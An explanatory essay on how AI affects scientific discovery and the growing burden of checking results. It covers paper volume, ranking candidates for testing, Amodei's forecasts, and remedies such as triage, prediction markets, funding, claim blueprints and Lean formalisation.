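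The growth in papers and the slowdown in discovery could have separate causes. Scientists may have made the easier discoveries first. Narayanan and Kapoor think this explains only part of the slowdown, because new instruments and new fields keep opening up easier questions. They haven't shown that publishing fewer papers would speed up discovery.

They also expect AI to spread errors, since scientists often write poor software and rarely share it. Errors in using older machine-learning methods have affected more than 600 papers in 30 fields. Researchers promised to share data and code for about 1,800 biomedical papers but did not do so for 93% of them, so outsiders could not have checked those papers even with unlimited time.

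One reader objected that the essay discusses the AI of mid-2025, while the leaders of AI companies are making predictions about much more capable systems. This objection weakens the argument about errors, because better models can write better code and find more mistakes. It is a weaker reply to the argument about attention, because better models would also let people publish more.

### Effort as a filter

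The effort of writing a paper used to discourage people who had little to say. Ma argues that peer review, citations and journal prestige all relied on this filter, though nobody designed it. AI has weakened the filter by making plausible papers easy to write, but the effort needed to check whether they are right has not fallen nearly as much.

Suppose careful authors in a field write 100 papers a year, 80 of them sound, and careless authors write 25, of which 5 are sound. A reader who picks a paper at random has a 68% chance of picking a sound one. If AI then lets the careless authors write 400 papers a year of the same quality, the field gains 75 sound papers a year, but the reader's chance falls to 32%.

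Some institutions have already adopted rules to limit submissions now that writing a paper takes less effort. In October 2025, a leading preprint server stopped accepting computer science survey articles that had not passed peer review. But reviewers also use AI. Ma cites an estimate that AI generated 21% of the reviews for one major AI conference.

Ma doubts that better AI will solve the problem. Careless authors can always use a less reliable system, and one person can produce hundreds of papers, each of which a checker has to examine. But some automated checks are easy to run in bulk, as Topaz's team showed with 97.1 million references. Ma's argument is stronger for claims whose evidence takes expert judgement to assess.

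Effort was also a crude filter, since it kept out researchers with little money or weak English as well as careless ones. It still works wherever AI hasn't made the underlying work easy. A chatbot can describe a new crystal in seconds, but a chemist still has to spend weeks in the laboratory to honestly report having made it. The filter has weakened most where public data or existing text are enough to produce a result.

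### Ranking before testing

AI can also help scientists decide what to test. *Artificial Intelligence and Scientific Discovery* (Agrawal, McHale and Oettl, 2023) models a scientist with very many candidates, such as molecules that might bind to a protein. A predictive model gives each candidate a probability of success. The scientist tests the most promising one first and works down the list, stopping at the first success or when the next test would cost more than its expected value. If a success is worth $1 million and a test costs $50,000, only candidates with at least a 5% chance are worth testing. Better predictions make success more likely and reduce the number of tests needed to find it.

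Suppose a laboratory has 1,000 candidates, of which 50 are true, and can carry out 100 decisive tests:

| | Random choice | Good ranking |
|---|---|---|
| True candidates found | 5 | 30 |
| True candidates left untested | 45 | 20 |
| True share of the 900 untested | 5% | 2.2% |

The ranking leaves as many candidates unchecked as random choice does, but the laboratory finds six times as many true ones and has less reason to check the rest.

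Discovery can speed up even as the queue grows. Suppose AI now generates 10,000 candidates, of which 500 are true, and a ranking puts 60 of the true ones in the top 100. If the laboratory tests those 100, it finds twice as many true candidates as before with the same number of tests, although the untested list has grown from 900 to 9,900.

Ranking also makes noisy checks more trustworthy. At the usual power of 0.8 and significance threshold of 0.05, about 46% of positive findings are true if 5% of the tested links are real. If ranking raises that share to 30%, about 87% of positive findings are true.

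*Artificial Intelligence and Scientific Discovery* also considers whether to test candidates one at a time or together. A chemist might have three candidates, each with an independent 50% chance of working, and need only one. Testing them one by one takes 1.75 tests on average, because the chemist stops at the first success. Testing all three at once always takes three tests and has the same 87.5% chance of finding one that works. If a test takes a day, the chemist has time to test them one by one. If it takes two years, testing one by one could take six years, so testing all three at once makes more sense. Slow fields therefore tend to use more tests for each success, which adds to the shortage.

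A recent study of space chemistry tested rankings on real discoveries. *Active Learning for Molecular Discovery* (2026) takes four starting dates and ranks about 1,400 candidate molecules at each for a search in TMC-1, a cold gas cloud. It then counts how many of the molecules that count as later detections appear near the top:

| Method | Detections in the top 100 candidates at each date (of 29) |
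|---|---|
| Combined ranking | 12 |
| How easy the molecule is to detect | 7 |
| Predicted abundance | 5 |
| Similarity to known molecules | 4 |
| Random choice | 2.1 expected |

The combined ranking found almost six times as many detections as random choice would, close to the ratio in the invented example. But it beat the detectability ranking only because of the first three dates. At the last date, the detectability ranking had all four detections in its top 100, while the combined ranking had two. With only 29 detections in total, chance could account for much of the difference between the two methods. Molecules that astronomers haven't detected may also be present but too hard to detect.

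### When rankings mislead

A predictive model learns from earlier results, so it can be unreliable for candidates unlike any that scientists have tested. Agrawal and colleagues suggest spending some tests on less promising candidates from poorly explored areas, because the results would improve later predictions. A laboratory that needs a success this year has little reason to run these tests, especially if competitors also benefit from the data. Agrawal and colleagues therefore argue for public subsidies for them.

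Rankings can fail more badly when developers train them on a proxy check. Suppose a model learns to predict a crystal's computed energy, and 80 of its top 100 candidates pass a check of that energy. If only 8 of those 80 form in the laboratory, the ranking predicts computed energy well but makes far too many crystals look possible to make. More calculations of the same kind won't correct this, so chemists would have to train the model on laboratory results, including failures.

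The basic model in *Artificial Intelligence and Scientific Discovery* assumes that a positive test is always right. A footnote relaxes this assumption, and its formula shows how much errors matter. If a fraction α of positive results are false, and each false one costs θ times what a true one is worth, a positive result has an average value of

v × [1 − α(1 + θ)]

where v is the value of a true one. If a false result does as much harm as a true one does good, θ is 1, and positive results are worthless once half of them are false. Studies that mine a survey without a hypothesis could easily exceed that share. In such a field, ranking candidates and running the same test on the best ones isn't enough, because researchers also need a better test.

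Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has said that AI suits scientific problems with a huge number of possible combinations, a clear goal to train on, and plenty of data or a good simulator. A field that meets the last two conditions usually has an easy way to test many examples. Ranking may therefore help least where decisive checks are so hard to carry out that few results exist to learn from.

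### Amodei's compressed century

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, expects AI to overcome many of these limits. In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, which Agrawal and colleagues quote, he predicted that AI would compress the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into the 5 to 10 years after "powerful AI" arrives. He thought it could arrive as early as 2026 or take much longer.

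Amodei acknowledged that cells and animals grow at their own speed, data can be missing, some systems are too chaotic to predict, and laws and habits slow people down. But he argued that AI could work around many of these obstacles over time, for example by inventing better instruments or laboratory tests that replace some animal experiments. He also thought that many trials are slow because the drugs have small or uncertain effects. Trial-size calculations support this, since a drug that works twice as well needs only about a quarter as many patients. At Davos in January 2025, he suggested that AI might make it possible to double the human lifespan within 5 to 10 years.

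His prediction implies progress between 5 and 20 times as fast as before. In the cancer replication project, a replication took 197 weeks on average, including 90 weeks of bench work, so eliminating everything else would make it only 2.2 times as fast. To progress ten times as fast, biologists would also need about 4.6 times as many useful results from each week at the bench. They could get part of that increase by running more experiments at once and part by choosing better ones. Tenfold progress is ambitious, but Amdahl's law doesn't rule it out.

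In *AI in Science*, Agrawal and colleagues note that the heads of AI companies may be too optimistic in their predictions and that bold timelines help them raise money. The economist Daron Acemoglu thinks AI is unlikely to transform the process of science within ten years. More intelligence would not automatically shorten some of the laboratory delays Blekhman lists, such as approvals, shipments and training. Narayanan and Kapoor add that AI can help every individual scientist without helping science as a whole.

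The two sides are partly discussing different things. Most of these critics start from existing tools, whereas Amodei described a system more capable than Nobel Prize winners in most fields. Even if such a system arrives soon, it will take years to find out whether he was right about medicine.

### Choosing which claims to check

Most proposals for managing a backlog accept that people can't check everything. Zong and Zhang (2026), in *AI-Native Academia Should Build a Community Verification Layer*, want to rank possible checks by what they would achieve:

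priority ∝ (fit × uncertainty × value × neglectedness × independence × marginal gain) / expected cost

Fit measures how competent a checker is for the task, and value reflects the consequences if the claim is true or false. A checker who shares a laboratory or an AI model with the author scores lower on independence. Marginal gain is how much another check would add to the existing evidence, so a first reproduction scores higher than a tenth summary.

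Suppose one claim is a lemma that takes 10 hours to check. Another claim, about a hospital treatment, matters 50 times as much but takes 5,000 hours. If the other terms are equal, the lemma's priority is ten times as high. Checking the lemma first is reasonable if the estimates are right, because 10 hours spent on the treatment would achieve very little. But a system with a steady supply of lemmas might never get to the treatment. It could avoid this by reserving some of its capacity for long checks.

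Zong and Zhang also want researchers to record the checks they already make while reading, teaching or reusing a paper, and to label how thorough each one was. The lowest label notes only that a paper is relevant, and the highest ones cover independent replication and successful use in practice. Researchers would give their judgement before seeing anyone else's, since experiments in other settings have found that people copy visible opinions. Nobody has tested the complete system, and Zong and Zhang say that pilot projects would have to estimate each term in the formula. The system would suit fields such as machine learning, where many people already read and rerun each other's work.

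Prediction markets, in which researchers bet on whether a finding will replicate, have more evidence behind them. The price gives an estimate of the probability that the finding will replicate. In 2021, Michael Gordon and colleagues pooled four such projects, covering 103 findings from the social and behavioural sciences. About half of the findings replicated, and the markets predicted 73% of the outcomes correctly. A funder could use prices to find the claims that experts doubt most or disagree about most.

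*The Verification Bottleneck* proposes combining such markets with statistical thresholds and software that flags anomalies. However, a market can't replace the decisive check, because someone has to replicate at least some of the findings to settle the bets. A market also works best when answers arrive within months, but traders who bet on whether a drug prolongs life may have to wait ten years for their money. Experts know little about new kinds of claims, so market prices for those claims may be no better than AI rankings.

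### Paying for more checks

A funder can also pay for more checks directly. At the average costs of the two large replication projects in biology, $10 million would pay for about 190 experiments like those in the American cancer project, or about 4,700 valid experiments like those in the Brazilian project, though the Brazilian costs probably leave out salaries.

In *Artificial Intelligence and Scientific Discovery*, Agrawal and colleagues consider testing capacity essential to getting the benefits of AI. Better predictions make each test more valuable, which gives laboratories a reason to invest in more tests, and the results of those tests improve the predictions. But investors in prediction and investors in testing may each wait for the other to act first, so the paper suggests a possible role for governments. In 2023 Canada awarded one of its largest federal research grants to a project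 on automated chemistry laboratories.

The A-Lab and the robots at Ginkgo Bioworks show that money can buy many more experiments. There is less evidence on whether funding replications improves the research that follows. Money would probably help most in materials science and in laboratory work with cells, where equipment and staff limit the number of tests. It can do less when experiments have to wait for mice to age or when few patients have the disease being studied.

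Training experts also takes years, so a sudden increase in funding may mostly raise what existing experts charge. Narayanan and Kapoor would also spend more on research into science itself to find out which of these measures work. Such research receives a fraction of a percent of science funding.

### Making claims easier to check

Ma's remedy is for authors to publish each paper with a "blueprint", a diagram that links each claim to its evidence and assumptions. A reviewer could examine one claim without reconstructing the whole argument, and attach an objection to the exact link that seems weak. Software would flag gaps, such as a claim presented as supported but with no evidence attached.

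The blueprint idea comes from a tool mathematicians use to plan large Lean projects. It splits a long proof into small statements so that many people, including some non-specialists, can work on it. Lean then accepts or rejects each piece. No program can do the same for most scientific claims, and Ma acknowledges that careless authors could generate plausible blueprints as easily as plausible papers. Whether blueprints save reviewers time is still untested.

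For a paper linking vitamin D to depression, a blueprint might state that the conclusion holds only if diet doesn't explain the link. A reviewer could then find the weakness sooner, but someone would still have to measure people's diets to test that assumption.

Medvedev, Krivoshchapov and Ostarkov (2026), in *Self-verifiable LLM-driven science and why it needs human researchers*, go further and formalise scientific reasoning in Lean. An AI agent proposes assumptions and derives a conclusion from them. Lean checks the derivation, and a scientist reviews the assumptions and the conclusion. In one task, someone has drawn ten black balls from a box of 50, and the agent must predict the colour of the next one. The agent's formal argument must state assumptions that an ordinary explanation might skip, for example that nobody puts the drawn balls back.

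Two AI agents each completed four tasks:

| Task | Lines of proof (two agents) | Lines a person had to check |
|---|---|---|
| Balls in a box | 363 and 289 | 23 and 24 |
| Fish in a lake | 428 and 207 | 97 and 39 |
| When to salt heating water | 329 and 273 | 41 and 27 |
| A cooling cup of coffee | 115 and 273 | 25 and 16 |

Across all eight attempts, people had to check about 13% of the lines. This percentage is a poor measure of time saved, because a line that states an assumption can take much longer to judge than a routine step. The scientists reviewed some attempts up to six times before accepting them. The tasks were also far simpler than a typical research paper, and someone had already written down what a good answer should contain.

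Cornelio, Ito and colleagues (2025), in *The Need for Verification in AI-Driven Scientific Discovery*, doubt that Lean can play the same role across the natural sciences as in mathematics. Scientists don't share one set of axioms, and current theories of gravity and quantum mechanics contradict each other. Translating a problem from ordinary language can also introduce mistakes. Medvedev and colleagues' approach partly avoids the need for shared axioms, because a scientist has to approve only the assumptions for the problem at hand.

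Formal reasoning could still prevent expensive errors. Cornelio and colleagues recall that NASA lost the $125 million Mars Climate Orbiter in 1999 because of a mix-up between two systems of units. A checker such as Lean could catch such a mistake if the formal statement recorded each number's units. Physics and engineering would benefit most, since much of their reasoning is already mathematical. In a drug trial, Lean could verify the statistical derivation but not whether a nurse recorded the right dose.

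### Which fields the remedies would help

Each remedy reduces some of the work of checking and leaves the rest:

| Remedy | Work it could reduce | Work that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Triage | Checks of claims that hardly matter | Every check that is worth doing |
| Prediction markets | Replications with an outcome experts can foresee | Enough replications to settle the bets |
| Funded capacity | Waiting for staff and equipment | Waiting for animals, patients and diseases |
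| Structured claims | Reconstructing an argument from prose | Collecting evidence |
| Formal reasoning | Checking each step | Judging assumptions and measurements |

Structured claims and formal reasoning mainly help in fields where readers can settle a question by following an argument. Results in those fields are often easy to check already. The fields also have good data for testing new tools, so developers will probably improve their tools there first. The triage formula divides by cost, which puts expensive checks at a disadvantage. Funded capacity is the exception, because a funder can choose to spend the money on the slowest fields.

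Cheap checks can still help fields where testing is expensive, by removing bad candidates early. Suppose 100 treatments are each waiting for a $1 million trial, and auditing the earlier data and code costs $1,000 per treatment. If the audits find fatal mistakes in the work behind ten treatments, spending $100,000 avoids $10 million in trial costs and frees volunteers for the other 90 trials. Those 90 would still take as long, and the audits save money only if companies and funders cancel the other ten.
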